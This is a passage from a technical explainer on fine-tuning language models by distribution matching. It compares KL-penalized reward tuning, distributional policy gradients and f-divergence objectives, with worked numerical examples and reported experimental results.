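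Korbak and colleagues later borrowed the baseline from reinforcement learning to make the updates less noisy. When the samples come from the current model, the baseline is Z. With batches of only 256 texts, the improved version got "amazing" into half of GPT-2's texts after about a million samples, while the original version never reached half.

The method extends to models that answer prompts, as most do, by giving each prompt its own target distribution and minimizing the average divergence over prompts. Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023) used this to tune a small summarization model with *disco*, a software library for these techniques. The constraints were that a summary should name at least four entities, such as people or places, and that every entity it named should appear in the source. After tuning, the model's summaries contained 45% of the entities in human-written reference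 summaries, up from 26%.

### The experiments on GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues tested their method on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, with texts of 25 to 40 tokens. Both the model and the texts are tiny by current standards, and the results matter mainly as the first direct comparison of the two approaches.

Nine of the 17 pointwise tasks required a particular word. These words ranged in frequency from "US", which appeared in about seven of every thousand base-model texts, to "amusing", which appeared in about six of every hundred thousand. Four tasks required a word from a list on some topic, such as kitchens or politics, and four required a classifier to give the text a certain label, such as "very positive" or "clickbait". The comparison methods were REINFORCE with the constraint as its reward, REINFORCE with P(x) as its reward, and the KL-penalty method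 of Ziegler and colleagues.

REINFORCE with the plain reward soon met the constraints more often than the other methods, but it also drifted farthest from GPT-2. On the "very positive" task, it repeated words like "quality" and "performance". With P(x) as the reward, it produced the same sentence in all 10,000 samples: "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" Ziegler's method produced that sentence 4,418 times and another 3,560 times, so two sentences made up about 80% of its output. The samples that Khalifa and colleagues printed from their own method each occurred once.

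The run with P(x) as its reward is the most informative because it used the same scores as the matching method. It looked for the text with the highest score, while the matching method tried to produce texts in proportion to their scores. The sentence about journalism is fluent, positive and relatively likely under GPT-2, so it is a reasonable result of a search for the highest score, but a model that can write only that sentence isn't much use.

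The comparison with Ziegler's method is less clear. Across the 17 tasks, that method met the constraints slightly more often than the matching method, but its text was less varied and its training less stable. In five tasks it lost much of its diversity. The matching method also came closer to the filtered distribution, but it was trained to do so. As Khalifa and colleagues note, the exact optimum of Ziegler's objective is the base model multiplied by exp(r(x)/β). With a reward of 0 or 1, this factor is the same for all acceptable texts, so the optimum keeps their proportions from the base model, as the filter does. A sentence that appears 4,418 times therefore shows that training ended far from the optimum, not that the objective favors repetition.

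Khalifa and colleagues had no baseline for the distributional constraints, because the reward methods cannot express them. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies and used the result as the base model for six experiments, four of which appear below.

| Experiment | Feature | Goal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proportion | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four proportions at once | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
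| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Sports only, half women | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| Science only, half women | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

All the proportions moved in the right direction, including one that had to fall while others rose. Business, which started near its goal, stayed there. A program used pronouns to decide whether a biography was about a woman, so the constraint was on pronouns. A model can therefore match a target closely and still reproduce flaws in the features used to define it. One printed sample describes "an american actress, singer, and beauty pageant contestant" and continues with "he".

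### Why the models fell short

The share of women reached 36.7% when the goal was 50%, and satisfaction of the pointwise constraints also stayed below 100%. Because the method states its target separately from the training, one can check whether the target was wrong or the model did not match it.

The target could have been somewhat wrong because the fit for λ stopped once the squared error was below 0.01. With a single feature, the share could be off by as much as ten percentage points, so a nominal 50% could have been 40%. Eikema and colleagues measured this error for biographies of scientists by using a slower method to draw texts from the target. They drew a text x from the tuned model π of Khalifa and colleagues and accepted it with probability P(x)/(kπ(x)), or with certainty if that ratio exceeded one. A larger constant k rejects more texts and brings the distribution of accepted texts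 closer to the target.

By their count, the tuned model on its own wrote about scientists 69.0% of the time and about women 27.3%. When they kept one text in a thousand, the figures rose to 99.8% and 49.5%. The target was therefore almost exactly right in this case, and nearly all of the gap came from the tuned model's failure to match it. Small errors in λ were visible in some of their other experiments, so a loose fit may explain a little of the shortfall there.

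Khalifa and colleagues suspected that their algorithm was not the only reason the model failed to match the target, and tested this with ordinary supervised training. They drew a million texts from GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing". These are true samples from the filtered distribution. They trained GPT-2 on most of them and held back 500 to measure progress. The model did best on the held-out texts when 56% of its own output contained "amazing". Further training raised that percentage, but only as the model began to memorize its examples. The shortfall may be partly due to having so few examples, but the *disco* experiment reached a similar 57% with the distributional policy gradient and many more samples.

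The forward KL itself offers part of an explanation. For a filtered target, Kim and colleagues prove that

KL(p||π) = KL(p||π′) − log(acceptance rate),

where π′ is the tuned model with its unacceptable texts removed, and the acceptance rate is the share of its texts that pass. A model that fails half the time pays only ln 2 = 0.69 nats for its failures. In the *disco* experiment the total divergence was 1.47 nats. Failures to include "amazing" account for 0.56 of that, and the other 0.91 comes from wrong proportions among the texts that did include it. So the objective puts fairly weak pressure on the last failures, and a model can often reduce its divergence more by improving the texts that already pass. Parshakova and colleagues had come within 2% of direct training on target samples, as measured by average log probability on test data, but their texts were strings of 30 binary digits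 with a simple pattern to include. Natural language gives a model far more proportions to get wrong.

Fine-tuning cannot eliminate failures, because a language model never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. Kim and colleagues conclude that anyone who needs a guarantee must also check outputs after generation. In their experiment, which required texts to contain the word "amazing", tuning Gemma-2B raised the acceptance rate from 0.23% to 41.6%. This reduced the average number of attempts per accepted text from 435 to about 2.4. The accepted texts were nearly as varied as the target distribution's. Asking for the word in the prompt also gave a high acceptance rate without training, but those texts were much more alike and tended to put "amazing" near the beginning.

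Correcting a proportion takes more sampling than applying a simple filter, because the sampler has to reject some acceptable texts. For the biographies of scientists, keeping one in ten of the tuned model's texts raised the share of women from 27.3% to 44.8%, and getting within half a point of the goal took about a thousand draws per text kept.

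## The view that reward tuning with a KL penalty is already distribution matching

Maximizing expected reward minus a KL penalty also minimizes the model's divergence from a target distribution, even if nobody has written that target down. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned the target briefly in 2019 without deriving it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues proved the equivalence in 2022 and concluded that KL-penalized tuning lies between reward maximization and distribution matching.

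### The equivalence

The target is the tilted distribution, the base model reweighted by the exponential of reward over β:

p(x) = a(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ a(x) exp(r(x)/β).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the target:

r(x) = β log( p(x) / a(x) ) + β log Z.

Now put this into the penalized objective:

J_β(π) = Σ π(x) [ r(x) − β log( π(x) / a(x) ) ]

= Σ π(x) [ β log Z + β log( p(x) / a(x) ) − β log( π(x) / a(x) ) ]

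= β log Z − β KL(π||p).

The term β log Z is the same for every tuned model, so the penalized reward rises exactly as the reverse KL from the tilt falls. The identity holds for every distribution π, not only the optimum. The two objectives therefore have the same best model even when the network cannot represent the tilt exactly, and their gradients differ only by the factor β. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, states the identity as a lemma and calls the solution classical.

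In the four-reply example, the tilt depends heavily on β.

| | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward 0) | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.00005 | almost 0 |
| B (reward 1) | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| C (reward 1) | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| D (reward 1.2) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Expected reward | 0.404 | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| KL divergence from the base model | 0 | 0.12 | 1.20 | 2.58 |

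At β = 0.1 the tilt has a penalized reward of 0.936, compared with 0.918 for the filtered distribution and 0.809 for a model that always gives D. Those shortfalls of 0.018 and 0.127 are β times each distribution's divergence from the tilt. At the optimum, every reply also has the same penalized reward, so moving probability from one reply to another no longer raises the average. D has a reward of 1.2 and a penalty of 0.264, because it is 14 times as likely as before. B has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.064. Both come to 0.936.

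As β approaches zero, the probability of D approaches one. If the reward comes from a verifier, which scores B, C and D equally, the limit is instead the filtered distribution.

The formula also works in reverse, so a developer can reach any target p that gives every text some probability by using the reward r(x) = β log(p(x)/a(x)). The earlier target, in which half of all biographies are about women, multiplied the weight of each biography of a woman by e^2.53. A KL-penalized reward maximizer has the same target if each of these biographies receives a reward of 2.53β, or 0.253 at β = 0.1. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues stress that, in practice, the developer chooses the target openly in distribution matching, while in KL-penalized tuning it results from a reward and a coefficient that people usually chose for other reasons.

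### The base model as prior, the reward as evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and then rescales the result. The tilt has the same form. Korbak, Perez and Buckley treat the base model as the prior and the tilt as the posterior. The evidence is the supposition that the output is optimal, and its likelihood given text x is exp(r(x)/β).

A likelihood cannot exceed one, so we first subtract the highest reward from every reward. This doesn't change the tilt, because the constant cancels when we divide by Z. At β = 1, the likelihoods of A, B, C and D are then 0.30, 0.82, 0.82 and 1. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 0.181, 0.246, 0.066 and 0.020, and dividing by their sum gives the tilt in the table.

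When the reward comes from human comparisons, the evidence has a fairly literal meaning, even though nobody observes an event called "optimality" and it may look like a device for getting the desired formula. Under the usual preference model, the odds that a person prefers D to B are exp(r(D) − r(B)), or 1.22 to 1 here. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the base model's odds of D against B by that factor. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 7.4, as though ten people had independently compared the two replies and all had chosen D. On this reading, 1/β is the number of times each comparison counts. This gives β the clear meaning that Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues had complained it lacks, but it also makes common settings look strange, since a β of 0.05 counts every comparison twenty times.

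The general approach, called control as inference, predates language models. It treats choosing actions as inferring what an agent probably did, given that it did well. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) traces the approach to work on control problems in which the exponential of a reward is treated as a probability. Most of that work had no pretrained model to serve as a prior. With a uniform prior, the KL penalty reduces to a bonus for randomness.

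### Choosing a target and reaching it

For Korbak, Perez and Buckley, the main benefit of the Bayesian view is that it separates modelling from inference. Modelling means deciding which distribution the tuned model should have, and inference means finding a way to sample from that distribution, at least approximately. A developer may choose a target that fails to express what people want, or may choose a good target but train a model that doesn't match it. The two sentences that dominated the output of Ziegler's method are an example of the second error.

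KL-penalized tuning is a form of inference that statisticians call variational inference. This method takes a family of distributions that are easy to sample from and searches it for the member with the smallest reverse KL from the posterior. Here the family consists of all the distributions the network can represent. The other main option is to leave the base model unchanged and do the inference during generation, most simply by discarding unacceptable texts.

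*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses this second option with agents built on commercial models whose weights are not available. It samples from the tilt over whole trajectories, the sequences of states an agent passes through during a task. Discarding bad trajectories only at the end would waste most of the computation, so it uses sequential Monte Carlo, which compares trajectories along the way.

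1. Run N copies of the agent in parallel, each taking its next step by sampling from the unmodified model.
2. Estimate how promising each copy's new state is. The exact quantity is V(s) = log E[exp(R/β)], where R is the total reward from that state onward and the average is over the unmodified model's continuations.
3. Multiply each copy's weight by exp( V(new state) − V(old state) + r(old state)/β ). The weight rises if the step went better than expected.
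4. At chosen steps, draw N copies at random in proportion to the weights, with repetition allowed, and reset the weights. Poor trajectories tend to disappear and good ones multiply.

With an exact V, the weighted trajectories approach the tilt as N grows. In practice, Hwang and colleagues train a smaller network to predict the ordinary sum of future rewards and use its prediction in place of V. They tested the method on online shopping, simulated science experiments and a crafting game. It beat prompting throughout, and with enough computation at run time it also beat GRPO, which changes a model's weights. This is good evidence that the tilt is a usable target without any fine-tuning. The results are less informative about how accurately the method matches the tilt, because in these experiments one can keep just the trajectory with the highest reward, which is then no longer a sample from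 the tilt.

Zhang uses regression to reach the same kind of target. At the optimum, the equation β log(π(x)/a(x)) = r(x) − β log Z holds for each reply separately, so one can train the model to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. Zhang replaces the base model a with the copy that generated the data, and estimates the unknown constant from that copy's average reward and its divergence from the model in training. Regression and reward maximization have the same solution if the network can represent the target. Otherwise they may produce different models, because regression minimizes the average squared log ratio between model and target, while reward maximization minimizes the reverse KL.

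### Whether the divergence does the work

Korbak, Perez and Buckley go beyond the equivalence and argue that distribution matching better explains why KL-penalized tuning works. Their argument has the form of a double dissociation, which psychologists use to separate two abilities by finding some patients who have lost only the first and others who have lost only the second. They argue that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty makes models degenerate, citing studies of translation, summarization, dialogue and code in which fluency or variety declined. Generation with distributional control works well, and it minimizes a divergence without being reinforcement learning. They infer that KL-penalized tuning succeeds because it minimizes a divergence, not because it maximizes reward.

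The first premise no longer holds for many current recipes, which set β to zero. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new tasks but lowered scores on the unrelated benchmarks much more.

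That comparison also counts against the second premise. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes a divergence without reinforcement learning, so by that premise it should have been the safe method. The problem was its target distribution. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network to tell even from odd and counted any digit of the right parity as correct, so many output distributions were perfectly accurate. Supervised training on an arbitrary one of these caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did, but supervised training on the one closest to the base model caused less. Across methods, the KL divergence from the base model predicted forgetting very well in this experiment (R² = 0.96) and fairly well in the language models (R² = 0.71).

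Korbak, Perez and Buckley were right that distance from the base model matters, but an explicit penalty is only one way to limit it. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that GRPO stays close to the base model because the model learns from its own samples. On the science task, a version of REINFORCE that used only correct answers stayed about as close as GRPO did, so penalizing mistakes was not the reason. An offline method that did penalize mistakes behaved like supervised training.

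The inference has two further gaps. The penalty does not reliably prevent collapse either, as Ziegler's two repeated sentences show. The reward matters too, because it is part of the target. If every text received the same reward, the target would be the base model and tuning would change nothing. Generation with distributional control depends on its features in the same way. The experiments compare ways of combining a reward or constraint with a reference distribution, so they cannot show that only one of the two is responsible for the results.

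The remaining argument is about scope. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call the reinforcement learning description a "redescription" that holds for one choice of reward and gives no reason for that choice. The matching description covers KL-penalized tuning, supervised fine-tuning, pretraining and generation with distributional control. That is a good reason to use it when comparing methods, but because the equivalence holds in both directions, it doesn't show that either description is the real one.

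### Why matching is not always reward maximization

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues show that the distributional policy gradient does not maximize the average of its pseudo-reward, P(x)/π(x). If it did, it would be a form of reward maximization.

Suppose a reward R depends on the model's parameters. Changing the parameters then has two effects on the average reward: it changes how often the model gives each reply, and it changes what each reply earns. The gradient has a term for each:

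∇E_{x∼π}[R(x)] = E_{x∼π}[R(x) ∇ log π(x)] + E_{x∼π}[∇R(x)].

The second term of the gradient is zero for an ordinary reward, because that reward does not depend on the model. A KL-penalized reward depends on the model through −β log π(x), which makes the second term −β E_{x∼π}[∇ log π(x)]. That average is always zero, so the usual algorithm can omit this term and still maximize the penalized reward.

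With P(x)/π(x) the second term does not vanish. It is in fact the exact opposite of the first, because the average pseudo-reward never changes:

E_{x∼π}[P(x)/π(x)] = Σ P(x) = Z.

With the filtered target in the running example, the average pseudo-reward is 0.40 for the base model, for the target itself, and for a model that gives B, C and D probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. An algorithm that maximized this average would therefore not change the model. The distributional policy gradient does change it because it keeps only the first term, which is the gradient for reducing the forward KL.

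The resemblance is still useful. When the algorithm estimates the first term from samples at a given step, it can treat the current pseudo-rewards as fixed, so techniques that make policy gradients less noisy carry over. One example is the baseline Z, which is easier to estimate than its counterpart in ordinary reinforcement learning, the average reward. Z stays the same throughout training, so samples from every stage can improve a single estimate, while the average reward changes with the model and the algorithm must estimate it again after each update.

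In the model that gives B too often, B's weight without a baseline is 0.33, so every sampled B raises B's probability. That probability falls overall only because the rare samples of C and D have larger weights. Subtracting a baseline of 0.40 changes B's weight to −0.07 and the weights of C and D to 0.60, so each sample moves the model's probabilities in the right direction.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues tested the baseline with the smallest GPT-2 on ten tasks, which included producing required words, controlling sentiment, and matching set proportions of topics and genders. The baseline reduced gradient variance, brought models closer to their targets, and helped them satisfy the constraints slightly better. It helped most with small batches. With the baseline, training in batches of 256 needed about a quarter as many samples as training in batches of 2,048 to reach a 50% success rate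 for the word "amazing".

### Exploration, luck and the limits of the analogy

O'Donoghue and colleagues object to the word "posterior" because a real posterior would include uncertainty about rewards, which are often unknown in reinforcement learning. In their example with N actions, the first always gives a reward of 1. The second either always gives 2 or always gives −2, with equal prior probability. All the others give slightly less than 1. Over a long series of choices, the agent should try the second action once, which reveals its reward and loses at most 3 compared with the best choice.

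Control as inference gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected reward. The second action's expected reward is zero, so with 100 actions and β = 1 the agent picks it about 0.4% of the time, even though it has a 50% chance of being the best action. A lower β makes this worse. O'Donoghue and colleagues found the same weakness in a grid where the only reward is at the end of one path. A standard inference-based method needed exponentially more attempts as the grid grew, while methods that tracked their uncertainty did well. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) adds that the standard method can keep losing reward at a constant rate however long it runs, and develops a version of inference that includes the uncertainty.

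The identity J_β = β log Z − β KL(π||p) still holds, since it is algebra, but these points limit how it can be used. The tilt at β = 0.05 gives D a probability of 0.74, but a model that produces D once in fifty attempts must still sample D before training can favor it. And if the reward model's estimate for D is uncertain, the tilt still treats that estimate as exact. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that inference-based methods do very well when exploration is not the bottleneck. Exploration is often not the bottleneck when tuning a strong base model, but it is when the model almost never solves the problem.

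Agents that use tools raise a different difficulty, because the tilt applies to everything in a trajectory, including events the model does not control. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 0.6 or gamble on a fair coin for a reward of 1 or 0, and the base model chooses each option half the time. At β = 0.1, about 96% of the tilted distribution consists of winning gambles. A model trained to imitate the choices in those trajectories would gamble 96% of the time and earn about 0.50 on average, which is less than the base model's 0.55. Taking the certain reward 73% of the time maximizes the penalized objective. The identity still holds, but no model can reach the target distribution, because no model can control how the coin lands. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, warns of the same confusion in training on successful trajectories, where a model can copy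 the actions but cannot reproduce the lucky outcomes. The problem does not arise in plain text generation, because the model chooses every token.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that they take the reward model as given, although it is an imperfect proxy for human preferences, and that their view offers little help in choosing settings such as β. They also note that their view does not explain an observation by researchers at Anthropic that, during training from human feedback, expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model.

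This last limit may be less serious than they thought. If rewards under the base model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the tilt raises expected reward by s²/β and has a KL divergence of s²/(2β²) from the base model. Eliminating β gives

gain in reward = s √(2 KL),

which is the observed pattern. In the four-reply example, the rewards are far from normal, but the formula still predicts a gain of 0.247 at β = 1, and the true gain is 0.251. At β = 0.1 it predicts 0.77 and the true gain is only 0.65, since rewards there cannot exceed 1.2. The calculation describes a series of exact tilts with different values of β. Why a single training run should pass close to them is still unexplained.

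### Tuning without a penalty

The tilt has no definition at β = 0, so the equivalence does not cover the many recipes without a base-model penalty. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, try to bring them in with a different target. For a right-or-wrong reward, they take the current model's own correct replies, in their current proportions. Let ρ be the probability that the model answers correctly, and let π⁺(x) = π(x) r(x) / ρ be this target. Every correct reply is 1/ρ times as likely under π⁺ as under π, so

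KL(π⁺||π) = log(1/ρ) = −log ρ.

Reducing this forward KL is the same as raising log ρ, where ρ is the probability of success. For a single prompt, the gradient of log ρ is 1/ρ times the gradient of expected reward, so both objectives push the model in the same direction.

They differ when training covers many prompts. The log objective gives a prompt with a 1% success rate forty times the weight of one with a 40% success rate, for the same gradient of expected reward. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the relation from a series:

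log ρ = −(1−ρ) − (1−ρ)²/2 − (1−ρ)³/3 − …

Ordinary reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, optimizes only the first term, so it is a first-order approximation to matching π⁺. The k-th term contains the chance that k attempts all fail, so the later terms matter most for hard prompts.

It is doubtful that this should be called distribution matching, because the target changes with the model. A model that always answers B is always correct, so its π⁺ is also "always B" and the divergence is zero. The divergence is also zero for the filtered distribution and every other mixture of correct replies, so a model can lose C and D without increasing it. In 2022, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues had already distinguished the fixed targets of KL-penalized tuning and distributional control from algorithms whose target changes during training.

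A moving target would do no harm if correct replies kept their proportions relative to one another. Huang, Yan and colleagues prove that they do under an ideal update that maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove a related result, that policy gradient without a penalty converges to the perfectly accurate model closest to the starting model. They describe training as alternating between selecting the correct replies and fitting the model to them. In the four-reply example with a verifier, one round of this gives exactly the filtered distribution.

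Ordinary gradient steps instead favor the correct replies that are already most probable. If each reply has its own adjustable score, as before, the gradient for a correct reply's score is proportional to the reply's current probability, so B gains on C and D throughout. When the error rate has fallen to about 1%, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.006, compared with 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 in the filtered distribution. Real networks share parameters among replies and may end up closer to the filtered distribution or further from it, but the theorem's result depends on how closely an update resembles a full fit to the correct samples.

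Huang, Yan and colleagues emphasize a different cause, the accumulation of sampling noise. They consider a model trained on its own replies, all with a reward of 1. On average, no reply's probability should change, but each batch contains too many of some replies and too few of others. If two replies are equally likely, a noisy step might make the split 60–40 in either direction. Both results are less varied than before, and the next batch comes from the narrowed model. Huang, Yan and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, expected variety falls at each step. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that collapse also occurs with exact gradients.

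Their remedy is a penalty on KL(π⁺||a⁺), where a⁺ is the distribution of the base model's correct replies. The model is penalized for changing the proportions among correct replies but not for abandoning wrong ones. In theory this removes the usual tradeoff between reward and penalty, because a⁺ has the highest possible reward and zero penalty, so it is the optimum for every positive β. The remedy therefore brings back a fixed target that depends on the base model. Huang, Yan and colleagues tested the penalty with GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on competition mathematics. It gave higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty that preserved about as much variety among correct answers. Models trained with no penalty did well on problems like those in training but collapsed on much harder ones.

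With graded rewards, however, repeatedly matching a moving target eventually gives the same result as reward maximization. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that reweighting by reward gives a conditional distribution when rewards are 0 or 1 at the end of a task, but not in general. If each reply is accepted with probability proportional to its reward, the reweighted distribution is again conditional, this time on acceptance. In the running example, each round of matching then multiplies the odds of D against B by 1.2, so D overtakes B after 15 rounds and eventually takes all the probability.

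Russo proves that even a single round of training on successful trajectories is an optimization. It gives the largest first-order improvement available within a fixed distance of the starting model, measured by the χ² divergence, which grows quickly when rare actions become common. The data determine this distance, which can be tiny. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the model chooses each half the time. Matching the successful choices raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. If the model repeats the procedure on its own new successes, the odds of the better action grow by about 2% each round, and after 230 rounds the model chooses it 99% of the time.

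## How the choice of divergence changes the tuned model

Khalifa and colleagues trained their models to reduce the forward KL, KL(p||π), while KL-penalized tuning reduces the reverse KL, KL(π||p). If the network can represent the target, the two have the same optimum, and so does any other divergence that is zero only for an exact match. If it can't, every available model has some error, and each divergence weights errors differently, so the best model by one measure may be a poor one by another.

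### One target and two imperfect models

Suppose the target gives two of four replies a probability of 0.49 each and the other two 0.01 each. The network can't represent this distribution, and the only choices are a concentrated model and a uniform one.

| | Target | Concentrated model | Uniform model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Second reply | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Third reply | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
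| Fourth reply | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 1.57 | 0.60 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.62 | 1.27 |

The uniform model has the lower forward KL, and the concentrated model has the lower reverse KL. Forward KL averages over the target's outputs, where the fourth reply appears 49% of the time. The concentrated model almost never gives that reply, which adds 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.01) = 1.91 to its forward KL, before a small offset from the first reply. Reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs, where the fourth reply hardly ever appears, so its near-absence has little effect. The concentrated model's reverse KL is 0.62, mostly because it gives the first reply twice as often as the target does.

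The uniform model puts half its probability on two replies that are very unlikely under the target. These replies have a total weight of 0.5 in the reverse KL and add 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.01) = 1.61 to it. In the forward KL, their total weight is only 0.02.

A mode is a region where a distribution has high probability, and this target has two. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual description of the two divergences, crediting Minka's 2005 work. Forward KL is mode-covering (or mass-covering), meaning it pushes the model to put probability on everything the target makes likely, so a model with too little capacity may spread its probability too thinly. Reverse KL is mode-seeking, so the model may concentrate its probability on one mode and leave out the rest.

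*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, calculates how little reverse KL penalizes a model for ignoring a mode. If the target consists of separate components and the model can reproduce only one of them, the reverse KL is −log of that component's weight. In the running example, the filtered distribution gives B, C and D probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. A model that always gives B has a reverse KL of −ln 0.75 = 0.29, while one that always gives D has a reverse KL of 3.0. B is therefore the best single reply, and the reverse KL of always giving it would still be 0.29 if the remaining 0.25 of probability were spread over a thousand replies.

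A model that drops half of a target in this way has a reverse KL of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Forward KL has the same value when the target is a filter and the model produces unacceptable texts half the time. Forward KL penalizes unwanted output lightly and missing output heavily, and reverse KL does the opposite.

Mode-seeking behavior at the optimum depends on the restriction to a single component. If the model in the first example could also represent the target itself, that choice would have a reverse KL of zero and beat both candidates. Training might still take a long time to get there. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) derives the gradients for distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. With a separate adjustable score for each reply, the upward push on a reply's score is p(x) − π(x) under forward KL and

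π(x) [ log( p(x)/π(x) ) + KL(π||p) ]

under reverse KL. For the fourth reply of the concentrated model, these are 0.48 and 0.045. If the model's probability for that reply had fallen to 0.0001, the forward push would be 0.49 and the reverse push 0.0009. Under reverse KL, a mode that the model has nearly lost is slow to return, even when the optimum includes it.

### The f-divergences

The two KL directions belong to a larger family of f-divergences. Each member uses a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

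D_f(π||p) = Σ p(x) f( π(x)/p(x) ).

If the target p gives every text nonzero probability, the average of π(x)/p(x) over the target's outputs is Σ π(x) = 1. The divergence is the average of f(π(x)/p(x)), so it is at least f(1) = 0 because f is convex. If f is strictly convex at 1, the divergence is zero only when π and p match exactly.

Setting f(t) = t log t gives the reverse KL, and f(t) = −log t gives the forward KL. Two other members are useful here:

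- Total variation uses f(t) = ½|1 − t|. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence uses f(t) = t log(2t/(t+1)) + log(2/(t+1)). It compares the model and the target with their average, and adds the KL divergences of the two from that average. (Many texts halve this sum.)

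In the example with two candidates, total variation is 0.48 for both, so minimizing it favors neither. Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.38 for the concentrated model and 0.35 for the uniform one, so minimizing it slightly favors the uniform model.

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, showed how to train a language model with any member of the family. Their method, f-DPG, generalizes the distributional policy gradient. The main step is short:

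∇D_f(π||p) = Σ p(x) f′( π(x)/p(x) ) ∇π(x)/p(x)

= Σ f′( π(x)/p(x) ) ∇π(x)

= E_{x∼π}[ f′( π(x)/p(x) ) ∇ log π(x) ].

The last line is an average over the model's own outputs, so the algorithm needs no samples from the target. To reduce the divergence, it follows the policy gradient with −f′(π(x)/p(x)) in place of the reward. As before, it treats this pseudo-reward as fixed within each step.

Forward KL gives the pseudo-reward p(x)/π(x), which yields the original distributional policy gradient. Reverse KL gives log(p(x)/π(x)) plus a constant. With the tilted distribution as the target, this equals r(x)/β − log(π(x)/a(x)) plus another constant, which is the KL-penalized reward of Ziegler and colleagues divided by β, up to a constant. The two methods that Khalifa and colleagues compared as competitors are therefore the same algorithm with different targets and choices of f. *EMA Policy Gradient*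 (2026) continues this work by deriving policy gradients for f-divergences in both directions, with the tilted distribution as the target.

Like the original method, f-DPG estimates Z from its own samples. An error in Z only rescales the step under forward KL, and under reverse KL it adds a constant that a baseline removes. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon need a more accurate estimate, because Z determines which texts count as overproduced. In a test where Go and colleagues knew the true Z, the estimates converged to it, and training with the true value made no significant difference.

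### What the pseudo-rewards do at the extremes

The ratio p(x)/π(x) is large when the model produces a text too rarely and small when it produces the text too often. The table subtracts a constant where necessary, so that a text with exactly the right probability gets zero. (Total variation has a jump at that point.)

| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | p/π = 100 | p/π = 0.01 | As p/π approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
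| Forward KL | p/π − 1 | 99 | −0.99 | −1 |
| Reverse KL | log(p/π) | 4.6 | −4.6 | no lower limit |
| Total variation | 0.5 if p > π, −0.5 if p < π | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(1 + p/π) − log 2 | 3.9 | −0.68 | −0.69 |

Under forward KL, the pseudo-reward for a text the model underweights grows without limit, in proportion to the ratio of the text's target probability to its model probability. This helps training recover missing parts of the target, but it also makes the estimates noisy. A text with a ratio of 1,000 gets over a hundred times the pseudo-reward of one with a ratio of 10, compared with only three times under reverse KL. With forward KL, a single rare sample can therefore determine the direction of a whole batch's update.

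Reverse KL instead gives its most extreme pseudo-rewards to texts that the target makes much less likely than the model does. If the target makes a text a million times less likely, the pseudo-reward is about −14, and it falls further as the target probability shrinks. The model quickly learns to avoid such texts, and it may also stop producing similar texts that are acceptable.

Total variation ignores the size of the error, which makes it robust to outliers. But late in training, when the model is almost right, tiny errors still produce pseudo-rewards of plus or minus 0.5, so the updates stay noisy when they should be fading. Jensen–Shannon resembles reverse KL for texts that the model produces too rarely and forward KL for those it produces too often. Its pseudo-reward grows only logarithmically in the first case and has a lower limit in the second, so it avoids the extreme values that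 forward and reverse KL produce.

### Why reverse KL cannot use a filter

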